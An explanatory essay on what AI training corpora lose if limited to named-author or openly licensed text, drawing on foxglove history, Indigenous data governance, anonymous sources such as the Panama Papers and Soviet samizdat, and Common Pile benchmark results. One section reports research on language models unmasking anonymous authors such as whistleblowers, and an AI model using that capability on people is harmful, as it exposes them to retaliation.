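In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist, for example, relies on many small muscular movements while attending to the ride as a whole. The cyclist can coordinate those movements but can't list them, and couldn't ride while concentrating completely on them. Polanyi called knowledge that we rely on in this way "tacit".

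Polanyi thought recognition worked the same way. The British police had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness could assemble a suspect's face, but the result was only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only in a film of him walking about. Polanyi argued that doctors and insect specialists likewise acquire "much diagnostic knowledge that they could not learn from books".

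If Polanyi was right, no corpus contains the whole skill of cycling, so part of it would be missing even if the unsigned pages were kept. Tests of everyday reasoning will also miss some of this tacit knowledge, because they consist of written questions. But Polanyi didn't claim that tacit knowledge can never be put into words. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, though never all of them, and researchers usually sign these studies. Signed text may therefore describe parts of a skill that no practitioner could have described.

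Polanyi, writing about teachers, also pointed out that any instruction leaves a gap that the pupil has to close by trying. A forum thread in which dozens of people report where they went wrong could plausibly narrow that gap more than one correct instruction does.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek described knowledge that people can often put into words but that matters only in one place or for a short time. His examples include a shipper who fills half-empty cargo steamers and an estate agent who earns a living from temporary opportunities. Such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", he wrote, because a statistician must combine things that differ in location and quality. Prices convey some of it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing why it is scarce or who noticed first.

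Hayek was arguing against central planning, and only part of his argument applies to training data. Unlike a statistic, a forum post can keep particulars, such as what it's like to take a trailer on a certain ferry on a Sunday. A rule that kept official statistics and dropped forum posts would bring back the lumping together of different cases that he described. This would hardly matter for the most fleeting facts, because they go out of date before training finishes and a model needs retrieval to use them anyway. It would matter more for local facts that stay true for years, such as which road floods every winter.

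The political scientist James Scott described similar knowledge in his 1998 book *Seeing Like a State*, using the Greek word *mētis* for what practitioners and local people know about their surroundings. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a commentary on the book, quotes his case for "the indispensable role of practical knowledge, informal processes, and improvisation". In one of his main examples, German scientific foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. This made the timber easy to count and harvest, but the second generation of trees grew poorly. By analogy, an institution rule would keep the foresters' timber tables and lose most of what the villagers knew about the woodland.

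Seabright, in *The Aestheticising Vice*, a review of Scott's book, objects that people like stories in which textbook knowledge fails, but forget this bias "once our children fall sick" or they have to board an aeroplane. His counterexample is a vineyard whose owners trusted textbook knowledge and became millionaires. Neither one vineyard nor one forest proves much, but Seabright is right that a good story about local wisdom is weak evidence that local wisdom is usually correct. A case in which somebody also recorded the failures is more useful.

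### Foxglove

In 1775 somebody asked William Withering, an English physician, for his opinion of a family recipe for dropsy, a swelling from excess fluid that is often caused by a failing heart. An old woman in Shropshire had long kept the recipe secret, and had sometimes cured people with it after regular practitioners had failed. The recipe contained twenty or more herbs, but Withering says in *An Account of the Foxglove and some of its Medical Uses* (1785) that it wasn't very difficult to see that foxglove had to be the active one.

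Most of what he added was about how to prepare and use the drug. At first he gave far too much, because he believed it had to cause nausea before it would make the patient urinate. He later found that nausea was unnecessary and that overdosing could even stop the flow of urine. The strength of the leaves varied with the season, so he had them gathered while the plant was in flower and then dried. He stopped boiling them, since boiling might weaken the drug. He also warned that people sometimes picked mullein leaves by mistake.

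A reader of the signed version therefore learns much more about safe use than the recipe alone could have taught, but almost nothing about the woman's own practice. Withering does not list the other herbs or say how she prepared them, whom she refused to treat or how often she failed. He had heard that the mixture caused violent vomiting and purging, and he thought its effect on the kidneys had gone unnoticed. We cannot tell whether she had noticed it, because he reports only what others told him about her.

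His record of his own failures is unusually good. He writes that publishing selected cases would have been easy, and perhaps flattering to his reputation, but that he included every case in which he had prescribed foxglove. He reprints a letter of 1777 to show how wrong he had been about the dose. But he first tried the drug among the poor people who came to him for free advice. He saw two to three thousand of them a year and was too busy to take proper notes. He later found two or three of those cases in his papers, and all were successes. Any harm from the early overdoses left no record that a corpus could include.

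Withering also followed up other folk uses of the plant, with mixed results:

- Common people in the West of England used it for consumption (tuberculosis of the lungs). In his hands it did "but little service", though he wanted further trials because of a handwritten note in an old herbal. The note promised infallible cures, but it also advised starting with small doses, and this caution persuaded him that the writer had real experience.
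- People in western Yorkshire drank foxglove tea for dropsy. A travelling tradesman from Yorkshire took it for asthma after his wife stewed a large handful of leaves in half a pint of water. Withering found him vomiting constantly, with blurred vision and a pulse of forty, and he barely survived.

The tradesman's wife knew the plant but not the dose, as Withering put it. A named source and professional training did not ensure that doctors learned how to use a remedy safely either. In 1779 Withering's friend Jonathan Stokes told the Medical Society at Edinburgh how Withering used the plant and what precautions were necessary. Stokes nevertheless saw a patient there whose doctors more than quadrupled the dose after her swelling had begun to subside. Her pulse fell to thirty-five, and she later died.

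Modern trials support the plant more clearly than the recipe, and the research described here did not test a mixture of twenty herbs. According to *Digoxin Revisited*, a review of foxglove-type heart drugs, the DIGIT-HF trial of 2025 gave 1,212 patients with advanced heart failure either a placebo or digitoxin, a compound found in foxglove. All were already on modern treatment. Over a median of three years, 39.5 percent of the digitoxin group died or had a first hospital admission for worsening heart failure, compared with 44.1 percent of the placebo group. That is about one patient spared for every 22 treated, according to *Heart failure evidence update 2026*. The difference in deaths alone could have been due to chance. In *Digitoxin in heart failure*, Abdelaziz, Tanboga and Fonarow (2025) ask whether the whole result might be noise. They reconstructed the trial's curves and found an early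 benefit, with the two groups converging later.

### Knowledge that needs a teacher, and knowledge that needs a thread

Foxglove suited publication because a physician could isolate the herb, weigh it and print a dose. Traditional navigation is harder to write down. In 1976 Mau Piailug, a navigator from the Micronesian island of Satawal, guided the canoe *Hōkūleʻa* from Hawaii to Tahiti without instruments. Anthropologists had already published books on Pacific navigation under their own names, but the Hawaiian organisers still wanted someone who could navigate that way. A book can list the stars that rise over an island, but people can less easily learn from it how to feel a change in the swell through the hull. This skill resembles Polanyi's example of a blind man who feels the ground at the tip of his stick.

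A named-author rule would keep the anthropologists' books and the public record that Piailug made the voyage. A model would lose little knowledge of his skill, because little of it was ever written down. But the rule could remove unsigned material from the community itself, such as a local school's teaching notes.

People do write down repair advice, but mostly under usernames. Suppose a dishwasher stops with an error code, and the manual's remedy is a new pump. On a forum, thirty owners report that they found a sliver of glass behind the pump wheel and fixed the machine for free by removing it. Two others found no glass and traced the fault to a cable. A signed repair guide might later include the tip about the glass but leave out the cable. A rule requiring named authors would keep the guide in the training data but exclude the thread, and with it the two reports that an owner who finds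 no glass would need.

Signed sources may be especially likely to leave out failures, because a failure reflects on the person who signs. Withering complained that the cases his medical correspondents sent him were mostly "too much selected", although he trusted the men themselves. A forum user with a made-up name has less reputation to protect, and so less reason to hide a failure, but may never come back to report that a fix lasted only a week. A healer selling a secret recipe also has a strong motive to hide failures.

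### Collectors as named sources

Republication can quickly remove the original holder of the knowledge. Withering at least mentioned an old woman in Shropshire. A review titled *An Account of the Fox Glove, and Some of Its Medical Uses*, published the same year as his book, replaces her with "empirical practice", which at the time suggested treatment by people without medical training. A catalogue lists only Withering, as does any citation of the book.

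Later accounts gave the woman an identity. In 1928 Parke-Davis, a drug company that sold digitalis, used a painting of her with Withering in an advertisement. Subsequent books called her Mother Hutton and described her as a skilled herbalist whom Withering had cheated of the credit. No record from her lifetime supports the name. Even Lee (2005), in *William Withering (1741-1799), a biographical sketch of a Birmingham Lunatic*, writes that Withering met a "wise woman", although Withering's own account mentions no meeting. Most of these books have named authors, so a model trained only on signed text could confidently repeat the invented name.

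Lee also writes that the German botanist Leonhart Fuchs recommended foxglove for dropsy in 1542, whereas Withering believed that no author had known of its effect on the kidneys. If Lee is right, the treatment was in a signed book for over two centuries while physicians overlooked it and at least one family used it. A treatment mentioned only once in a training corpus might have just as little effect on a model.

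A healer who is unnamed in print may still have been known by name locally. Anne Griffith (1734–1821), of Aberdaron in Wales, also treated heart conditions with foxglove, and a local man's studies preserved her name. The Shropshire woman's neighbours presumably knew her name, but Withering never wrote it down, so a rule requiring the original source's name would exclude her story.

### Crediting a community

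Colonial and academic collecting repeated this pattern on a much larger scale. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, note that research data historically belonged to the researcher, and that non-Indigenous governments and institutions hold most data about Indigenous peoples. They define such data broadly, including oral histories, clan knowledge and knowledge of lands and animals, as well as records that outsiders made about the community. An anthropologist's signed book of an Indigenous people's stories would therefore count as Indigenous data.

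The CARE principles came out of an Indigenous-led workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in 2018. They complement the FAIR principles, a widely used set of guidelines for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR is about how easily people can use data, and CARE adds who benefits and who decides:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
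- Authority to control: they should set the rules for its use, and take part in decisions about data that others hold.
- Responsibility: users should maintain respectful relationships with the people the data came from and help them build their own capacity to work with it.
- Ethics: the people concerned should judge the benefits, harms and possible future uses by their own values.

In November 2025 the engineering association IEEE published a technical standard, in the form of a recommended practice, for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data (IEEE, 2025). Baker (2025) reports in *U of A expert leads process to codify the first global standard* that Stephanie Russo Carroll, the lead author of the CARE paper, led its development. According to IEEE's abstract, the standard explains how to embed provenance digitally in a way that connects data to people and place and, where appropriate,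 helps those people share in later benefits. It applies to historical collections as well as new data, according to *IEEE Provenance* from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA), which hosts the CARE principles. As a recommended practice, it doesn't compel model developers to do anything.

With records of this kind, a developer could admit text on the authority of a named community. A rule requiring a named person would still exclude the text, but a rule that accepts institutions could treat a tribal government or community archive as the accountable body. This seems a sensible fix because a community, unlike a long-dead collector, can correct an account of its own history.

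Crediting a community works less well where no organised body represents it. Nobody can speak for the people who drank foxglove in eighteenth-century Yorkshire, and the knowledge of how to carry a full cup upstairs belongs to no particular group. A community's name can also hide disagreement. Withering found people using the same plant for dropsy in one county and for consumption in another, and a label such as "English folk medicine" would combine the use that worked with the one that didn't. Families and elders within one Indigenous nation may also tell a story differently, so a good record would say whose version it is, if that person agrees. Wikipedia's editors have faced related difficulties when arguing over oral citations.

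### The right to keep knowledge out

Authority to control knowledge includes authority to refuse to share it. Carroll and colleagues see this as in tension with open data and machine learning, which favour wide sharing. They draw on the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, whose Article 31 recognises a right to control traditional knowledge, including medicines and oral traditions. The declaration isn't a binding treaty. Copyright also offers little help, because it protects wording rather than knowledge and has expired on most early collections.

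The case for refusal is fairly strong when the knowledge is sacred, or when outsiders could use it to strip a site of plants or artefacts. It is also much harder to remove a text from a trained model than to take a book off a shelf. The obvious argument for disclosure is that it benefits the public. The Shropshire family kept its recipe secret, and patients far beyond Shropshire gained when Withering published what he had learned from it. Secrecy can also be dangerous, because nobody outside the family can check the dose.

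This argument justifies less than it seems to, because the benefit came from years of work on a drug that saved lives, and few stories or ceremonies in a training corpus offer anything similar. Respect for a community's authority also doesn't always lead to secrecy. Piailug chose to teach Hawaiians, who were outside his own community, and one of his students, Nainoa Thompson, navigated *Hōkūleʻa* to Tahiti in 1980.

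A named-person rule handles a community's refusal to share knowledge badly because it takes no account of whose knowledge a text contains. It would admit an explorer's signed account of a ceremony that the community wants to keep private, and exclude an unsigned page on which the same community explains what it is happy to share. The licence rule would also admit the explorer's account if it was old enough. To honour a refusal, a developer would need a record of which community each text came from and what terms that community has set. For most old collections, somebody would first have to ask the communities for their terms.

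## What is known only because someone hid their name?

The Shropshire healer is unnamed because a physician didn't write down her name. Other people keep their names out of print on purpose, and some of what they know would never have reached the public otherwise. A named-person rule would remove their own writing, but not necessarily everything others learned from it, because journalists, historians and mathematicians often republish such knowledge under their own names.

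### Why people don't sign

Many of the reasons people hide their names are ordinary. Scientific journals usually hide reviewers' names so that junior researchers can criticise senior ones. On 4chan, a discussion site, people post without a name by default. William Gosset, a brewer at Guinness, published a famous statistical test in 1908 as "Student" because Guinness restricted what its staff could publish. People write about addiction, debt or abuse under invented usernames because they are ashamed, or because a relative might read it. Others are breaking a confidentiality agreement or a secrecy law, and some could go to prison or be killed.

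A writer who signs gets some credit but risks retaliation from the people described. Accusing a secret police force is far riskier than accusing a café, but may not earn much more credit. Detail adds to the danger because it narrows down who could have written the text, from the thousands who might make a vague complaint about a ministry to the people who were in the room for a particular meeting. The most informative testimony about the most dangerous people is therefore the least likely to be signed, and a named-person rule would remove a larger share of it than of restaurant reviews.

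One exception is Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who signed *The Gulag Archipelago*, his history of the Soviet prison camps, and whose fame gave him some protection. He still held back the finished book for years for the sake of people still living, and published it only after the KGB, the Soviet secret police, seized a copy. His statement about this appears in Amnesty International's *A Chronicle of Current Events* (1976), a translation of an underground Soviet journal. The book also relies on 227 witnesses whom he could not safely name.

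### An unsigned proof

On 16 September 2011 an anime fan asked on 4chan how few episodes somebody would have to watch to see a series in every possible order. An anonymous user replied in less than an hour with a proof that the number could not be below a certain minimum, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mystery Math Whiz and Novelist Advance Permutation Problem* (2018). For a series of *n* episodes, the minimum is

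*n*! + (*n*−1)! + (*n*−2)! + *n* − 3

where *n*! means all the whole numbers from 1 to *n* multiplied together. For the 14 episodes in question, this comes to 93,884,313,611.

Mathematicians call a list that contains every order a superpermutation. With three episodes, the list 123121321 contains all six orders in nine entries, which is exactly the minimum. The proof works by counting entries that no list can avoid:

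- The first order takes *n* entries, and each of the other *n*! − 1 orders needs at least one more.
- Adding a single entry can only move the first episode to the end, as in 123, 231, 312, so after *n* orders the list is back where it started. The orders therefore form (*n*−1)! rings, and each move to a new ring costs at least one extra entry. That adds (*n*−1)! − 1.
- The cheapest moves between rings can reach only *n* − 1 rings before something more expensive is necessary. A similar count then adds (*n*−2)! − 1.

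Nathaniel Johnston, a mathematician, found a copy of the post through Google a few days later. He thought it was plausible but didn't check it carefully. Mathematicians then believed they knew the exact answer, *n*! + (*n*−1)! + … + 1!, so a proof of a minimum wasn't very interesting. In 2014 Robin Houston disproved that formula by finding a list of 872 entries for six episodes, one fewer than the formula's minimum. The anonymous proof still attracted little attention until October 2018, when the novelist Greg Egan found a much better general method for making short lists and Johnston reminded other mathematicians of the post.

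Writing up the proof then took only days. Houston (2018), in *The lower bound n! + (n-1)! + (n-2)! + (n-3)*, announced a first write-up on 20 October that still had a gap. Two days later he replied to Vatter (2018), who had announced a new paper that called it "remarkable" that nobody had improved an older lower bound. The anonymous proof had improved it seven years earlier, but Houston explained that it was hard to cite because it was on a wiki page credited to "Anonymous". On 25 October, Anonymous 4chan Poster, Houston and colleagues (2018), in *A lower bound on the length of the shortest superpattern*, set out the argument formally, with the unknown poster as first author.

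A proof is the easiest kind of anonymous knowledge to vouch for, because a competent reader can check it without knowing anything about its author. Even so, vouching for this one took seven years, and nobody has learned the poster's name. The signed accounts that followed aren't all reliable. A book from Open Book Publishers says Houston rediscovered the post in 2014 and credits this with overturning the old formula, but according to Quanta Magazine, Houston found his 872-entry list by computer, using methods for planning the shortest route through many cities.

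### John Doe and the Panama Papers

In 2015 someone calling themself John Doe offered data to Bastian Obermayer, a reporter at the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The source insisted on encrypted messages, refused to meet and said exposure would put their life in danger. They eventually sent 11.5 million internal documents from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up shell companies, according to a history of the project by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ).

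The reporters could not ask who John Doe was, so they checked the documents. They already had about a million files from an earlier leak at the same firm and spent hours confirming that the two sets matched. They also compared the files with public registers, witness testimony and court rulings, according to Firstpost. The first stories appeared in April 2016, 13 months after Obermayer told ICIJ about the source. More than 370 journalists worked on them, the prime ministers of Iceland and Pakistan lost office, and by 2022 governments had recovered over $1.36 billion in tax, according to ICIJ.

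The documents could easily have gone unreported. In a statement printed in ICIJ's *Panama Papers Source Offers Documents To Governments, Hints At More To Come* (2016), John Doe writes that editors at several major outlets had looked at documents and declined to cover them, and that WikiLeaks never answered its tip line. John Doe is the only source for this, but ICIJ had a similar experience. An American broadcaster turned the project down about two months before publication, after the team had traced $2 billion to offshore accounts connected to Vladimir Putin.

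In the statement, John Doe explains the secrecy by citing what happened to other whistleblowers, including Edward Snowden, who was stranded in Moscow. In 2022 they also cited the murders of two investigative journalists and said that the Russian government wanted John Doe dead. The evidence for this last claim seems weak, since according to Investment International's *Panama Papers whistleblower demands EU bring rule of law to Malta*, John Doe was referring to a docudrama on the broadcaster Russia Today. The general fear is still reasonable, given whose finances the files exposed. John Doe has not revealed even their gender, and told an interviewer that they may have to wait until their deathbed to reveal their name (The Guardian, 2022).

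ICIJ and its partners refused to give the files to law enforcement, and John Doe says the German police repeatedly declined further data. A named-person rule would cause neither gap, since even an unrestricted corpus can't include unpublished files. If the reporter's name is enough to make an article attributable, a model trained on signed articles would learn nearly everything the leak made public.

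### The *Chronicle of Current Events*

From 1968 to the early 1980s, a typewritten Moscow journal called *A Chronicle of Current Events* reported arrests, political trials and conditions in camps and psychiatric hospitals across the Soviet Union. Readers retyped it with carbon paper and passed on the copies, a practice known as samizdat. In *Human Rights Year continues* (1968), the editors insisted that the journal was legal but said they couldn't print a postal address because of "peculiar notions about law and freedom of information" in certain Soviet organisations.

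Only six weeks after the date on the *Chronicle*'s first issue, KGB chairman Andropov (1968) told the Communist Party leadership in a secret memorandum, *“A Chronicle of Current Events” (11 June 1968, 1372-A)*, that Pavel Litvinov, Natalya Gorbanevskaya, Pyotr Yakir and others were behind the publication. Gorbanevskaya had indeed compiled the first issue. Anonymity probably did more to protect the typists and the people who sent reports from the provinces and the camps.

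Outsiders could judge the *Chronicle* only by its record. The editors marked information they had not fully verified and printed corrections, some very small. One, in *CCE about itself*, changes a lieutenant's location from the camps of Mordovia to those of the Komi republic. Amnesty International began publishing translations in 1971, and Peter Reddaway turned the first eleven issues into a book, *Uncensored Russia*, in 1972. Amnesty wrote that it could not guarantee the truth of everything in the journal, but regarded it as "an authentic and reliable source of information".

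The delay varied widely. Radio Liberty, an American-funded station, broadcast issue 28 in Russian on 6 June 1974, a month after its release, according to Blinken OSA Archivum's *Letters And Documents / Chronicle of Current Events. Issue 28* (1974). Amnesty didn't publish issues 40 to 45 in English until 1979, around two years after the last of them came out, according to *ABOUT (2026)* on the *Chronicle*'s English website.

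KGB threats stopped publication of the underground journal *A Chronicle of Current Events* in 1972, delaying issue 28. The Baltimore Sun's *Dissident newsletter defies Soviet police* (1974) put the gap at 18 months. When the journal returned in May 1974, Sergei Kovalev, Tatyana Velikanova and Tatyana Khodorovich signed a statement accepting responsibility for distributing it. They hoped this would make it harder for the KGB to blame others. The KGB arrested Kovalev that December, and prosecutors used the statement as evidence that he had sent the journal abroad, according to the *Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania*, another underground journal.

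The *Chronicle* covered the trial in *The Trial of Sergei Kovalyov, December 1975* (1975). The prosecution had examined 694 of the journal's reports, on 172 cases. It called every one of them false, according to an eyewitness account in The Spectator. That is hard to believe of a journal careful enough to correct a lieutenant's location. The court sentenced Kovalev to seven years in labour camps and three in internal exile.

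NZPA-Reuter's *Russia denies trial report* quotes Alexander Sukharev, the first deputy minister of justice, dismissing Western reports of persecution as "fantastic lies". The article also misstates the sentence as ten years in a camp followed by exile. A rule that required a named person would admit Sukharev's denial and exclude the *Chronicle*'s account of the trial. A rule that accepted institutions would admit Amnesty's translation, but also the state-controlled press.

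Issue 59 of the *Chronicle* never reached readers because the KGB seized it during its final preparation, and it is missing from the issues now available online. Historians have since identified most of the chief editors, but many of the people who typed copies or supplied reports remain unknown.

### Deleted reports on Covid-19

Chinese volunteers who saved censored reports on Covid-19 faced a different problem, because journalists had signed many of those reports. In March 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an interview with Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department of a Wuhan hospital. She said her superiors had reprimanded her after she shared a laboratory report about a patient in December 2019. The article disappeared from Chinese platforms within hours. Readers reposted it in Morse code, emoji and other disguises to get past automatic censorship.

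Volunteers also kept an archive of deleted articles, called Terminus2049, on the code-sharing site GitHub. In this case, the people copying the articles were the ones who needed to hide. A rule that requires a named author and relies on bylines would admit a signed article from such an archive. But a developer who also wanted to confirm where the text came from would find nothing at the original address and would have only a copy kept by strangers.

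The best available check is to compare copies. This worked well for the Ai Fen interview because many people had saved it and foreign newspapers reported on it within days. Posts that nobody saved are lost, and posts that only one volunteer saved can't be checked this way.

The public knows the names of two of the volunteers, Chen Mei and Cai Wei, because Beijing police found and detained them in April 2020. In August 2021 a court sentenced each of them to 15 months in prison for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble".

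### Do the names come out eventually?

A defender of a named-person rule could reply that journalists and historians eventually supply a name, so the rule only delays knowledge. This is largely right for the main facts in these cases. A model trained today only on signed books and articles could explain the superpermutation proof, the Panama Papers and Soviet political trials reasonably well.

But journalists and historians usually supply their own names rather than their sources'. John Doe and the 4chan poster are still unidentified. In the Soviet and Chinese cases, the police learned names that readers did not have. A rule that requires the original source's name would therefore exclude much of the signed reporting too. The delay also matters, because a model trained on signed mathematics in early 2018 would probably have lacked a proof that had been online for over six years.

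These cases are also a biased sample, because they are well known only because somebody vouched for them. Johnston happened to type the right words into Google, and John Doe happened to reach an interested reporter. Nobody can count the leaks that no editor opened or the sound arguments still unnoticed on old forums. The reply is therefore least reliable for this kind of knowledge, which is also the hardest to study.

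### Forgeries and smears

Anonymity protects liars too. In 1983 an Indian newspaper, *Patriot*, printed an anonymous letter, supposedly from an American scientist, that blamed the US military for AIDS. The KGB had planted it. Jakob Segal, an East German biophysicist, later promoted a version of the story under his own name, and newspapers in many countries repeated it. A rule requiring a named author would have excluded the letter but admitted Segal's writing.

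Editors usually know the identity of a source they don't name in print, so they can ask how the person learned the information and what they stand to gain. They also look for a second source who didn't get the story from the first, compare documents with records they already trust, and put the allegation to the people it concerns. With John Doe, editors could check only the documents and their contents.

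Comparing a document with trusted records can fail if those records are also false. In 1983 the German magazine *Stern* bought what it believed were Hitler's diaries through a reporter who would not tell his editors where they came from. Handwriting experts matched the diaries to other samples, but Konrad Kujau, who forged the diaries, had also forged some of those samples. The Mossack Fonseca comparison was much stronger because it used public records that no leaker controlled and about a million files from an earlier source.

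A language model has no access to this checking unless the article describes it. An unsigned allegation on a forum can use almost the same words as a carefully verified one in a newspaper. This is a good reason to give weight to editors' judgement, as an institution rule does, unlike a strict named-person rule.

### When AI can name the writer

A developer might hope to avoid these losses by using AI to work out who wrote unsigned text, which is now possible for some writers. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no other writing samples.

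The strongest test used 15,136 reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the link between each review and its author had ever been public, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55 percent of the time. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving the model the conference's public list of reviewers raised its success from 55 to 76 percent. An employer looking for a leaker also has a list of suspects, and probably their emails. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested a similar situation, in which someone already has a few guesses about who wrote an anonymous paper. Language models picked the right author 42 percent of the time, and human researchers 11 percent.

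On Reddit, Fable 5.2 named the username behind 31 percent of recent comments. The rate was 69 percent for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over the previous year, 13 percent for those with 1 to 50 posts, and 2 percent for those with none. The model's familiarity with a writer mattered most. It identified none of the reviews by people it rated as completely unfamiliar and 76 percent of those by people it rated as very familiar. More computation helped only a little with unfamiliar writers, and at the highest setting the model named 8 percent of unfamiliar Reddit accounts.

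This makes AI a poor way to fill a named-author corpus. Fable 5.2 named an author with at least 25 percent confidence for about a quarter of the public texts in the study, and 87 percent of those names were right. If a developer accepted only such answers and the same rates held, 1,000 unsigned texts would yield about 218 correct names and 32 wrong ones, leaving 750 texts without a name. Most of the correct names would belong to people who already write a lot in public. A clerk whose only public writing is one account of a fraud would probably stay unidentified, so the rule would still exclude that account.

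Identification could be disastrous for the people it correctly named. Desai and colleagues are especially concerned about whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse. A corpus with their names added would give persecutors a list of them. If the developer published it, anyone could download it, and removing a name later would not remove it from the copies. Wrong names could be as harmful, because a government or an abusive former partner might punish someone for a text they never wrote.

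Even a username can put someone at risk. People often open a second account to discuss something they are ashamed of, and linking it to their main account, which may mention their town and job, could be enough to identify them. The study did not test this, but the same clues of style and subject would presumably help link the accounts.

Writers have few good defences. When another AI rewrote the text, two models' success rate on a smaller set of private reviews fell from about 41 percent to about 15 percent, but Claude Opus 5.5's rate on Reddit fell only from 17 to 10 percent. Companies could train their models to refuse. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used it through Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they used the programming interface for outside software.

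Training a model only on sources with named authors would protect some writers from being identified, because the model would have much less chance to learn the habits of people who write only under pseudonyms. It could still identify many of the conference reviewers, presumably from the papers they have signed.

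## What do models trained on openly licensed or old printed text lack?

Models trained entirely on restricted text are a better guide than single cases, such as foxglove and the Panama Papers, to how much a model would lose under a rule about sources, though none of these models followed a named-person rule. A model trained on openly licensed text does about as well on academic subjects as one trained on ordinary web pages, but worse on some questions about everyday activities. Models trained on old print know much less, but much of that gap comes from the text's age and scanning errors.

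### What the Common Pile contains

Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile from 30 sources. These include research papers, program code, US patents going back to 1782, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, free textbooks, books whose copyright has expired, Wikipedia and about 330,000 smaller wikis. There is also text from Stack Exchange, programmers' discussions on GitHub, chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system, transcribed videos and a little openly licensed web text. Apart from Wikinews, the dedicated news text comes from only 20 outlets, including the Russian exile site Meduza and Iran's Tasnim agency.

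Filtering reduced the eight terabytes to 1.8. To decide how much weight to give each source, the team trained a small model on each of the larger ones separately and used the test scores as a rough guide. The final mixture included a quarter of the patents and US government publications, and six copies of Stack Exchange and the GitHub discussions. The weights were partly based on judgement, but they suggest that, page for page, text posted under usernames was more useful for these tests than official documents.

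Research papers make up about 34 percent of the tokens in the resulting mixture, forums and chats 20 percent, program code 13 percent, and wikis 10 percent. The news outlets make up 0.04 percent.

### Tests of everyday knowledge

Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of seven collections, so differences in score should come mainly from the text. They call their filtered mixture, and the models trained on it, Comma. The table gives results for four of the seven collections, including FineWeb, a collection of ordinary web pages. The sample questions are invented but resemble the real ones. The number after each test's description is roughly the percentage a model would get by guessing.

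| Test | Invented question in the same style | Comma | FineWeb | KL3M | Common Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: school, university and professional subjects (25) | Which organ makes insulin: the liver, the pancreas, the spleen or the kidney? | 29.5 | 29.1 | 26.3 | 27.0 |
| ARC: school science (25) | Why does a metal spoon feel colder than a wooden one from the same drawer? (four explanations) | 38.0 | 38.0 | 31.8 | 34.2 |
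| HellaSwag: what happens next (25) | A man wets a dog in a bathtub and opens a bottle of shampoo. What does he do next? (four endings) | 39.9 | 48.2 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
| PIQA: practical tasks (50) | To keep a screw on the tip of a screwdriver, do you dab the tip with wax or with oil? | 65.8 | 73.4 | 58.2 | 61.0 |
| CommonsenseQA: ordinary things and places (20) | Where would you leave a wet umbrella: on a bookshelf, a porch, a bed, an oven or a desk? | 29.6 | 33.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |

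Comma, which Kandpal and colleagues describe as the best corpus for MMLU and ARC, ties with FineWeb on ARC and leads it by only 0.4 points on MMLU, where the models trained on each do barely better than guessing. The MMLU lead depends on ready-made exercises, such as question-and-answer pairs, that make up half a percent of Comma's mixture. Without them, the score falls to 28.7, slightly below FineWeb's.

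The gap on everyday questions is much larger. On HellaSwag, the Comma model scored 15 points above guessing and the FineWeb model 23. On PIQA, the margins were 16 and 23.

Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the Common Pile lacks the kinds of text that help models do well on HellaSwag. They cite Wettig and colleagues, who found that scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports, all of which are scarce in the Common Pile. The way HellaSwag was made supports this, because its creators took many of the situations from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, and others from captions to short videos. Anyone can read wikiHow for free, but its licence forbids commercial reuse, so the Common Pile's rules exclude it.

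Nobody tested the suggestion by adding blogs and tutorials to the mixture, but results from other collections offer some indirect support. A model trained on the Pile, an older corpus that includes copyrighted books, scored 35.8 on HellaSwag, four points below the model trained on Comma. (The paper's discussion places Comma behind the Pile on this test, but its full results show Comma ahead.) So including unlicensed text doesn't seem to help much by itself. The two collections that did better than Comma both consist of general web pages.

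### Larger models

Results from small models don't show whether more training would close the gap. Kandpal and colleagues therefore trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, the second on two trillion tokens. They compared the second model with Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta with about the same number of parameters and training tokens. The table also includes Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as a more modern reference point, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

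| Test | Comma v0.1-2T | Llama 2 | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 49.8 | 45.8 | 77.0 |
| HellaSwag | 64.4 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| PIQA | 72.5 | 76.7 | 78.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 64.0 | 62.8 | 66.4 |
| SocialIQA | 52.3 | 50.8 | 55.0 |
| HumanEval | 44.2 | 26.1 | 94.5 |

SocialIQA is about how people feel and react. HumanEval is a programming test in which a model writes short Python functions. Its score here is the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in ten attempts.

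The gap in everyday knowledge is narrower than the small models' results suggested. Comma scores slightly higher than Llama 2 on CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, so it doesn't lack common sense in general. It is behind on PIQA and nearly 12 points behind on HellaSwag, which both concern physical activities and the order in which people do things. Qwen3, trained on 18 times as much text as Llama 2, scores 31 points higher than Llama 2 on MMLU but less than one point higher on HellaSwag. Llama 2 had apparently learned most of what a model of this size learns about such activities from web text, and Comma had not.

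Comma averaged 57.4 over all eleven tests, compared with 55.8 for Llama 2. This lead comes entirely from two programming tests. On the other nine, Llama 2 averaged 62.1 and Comma 60.6.

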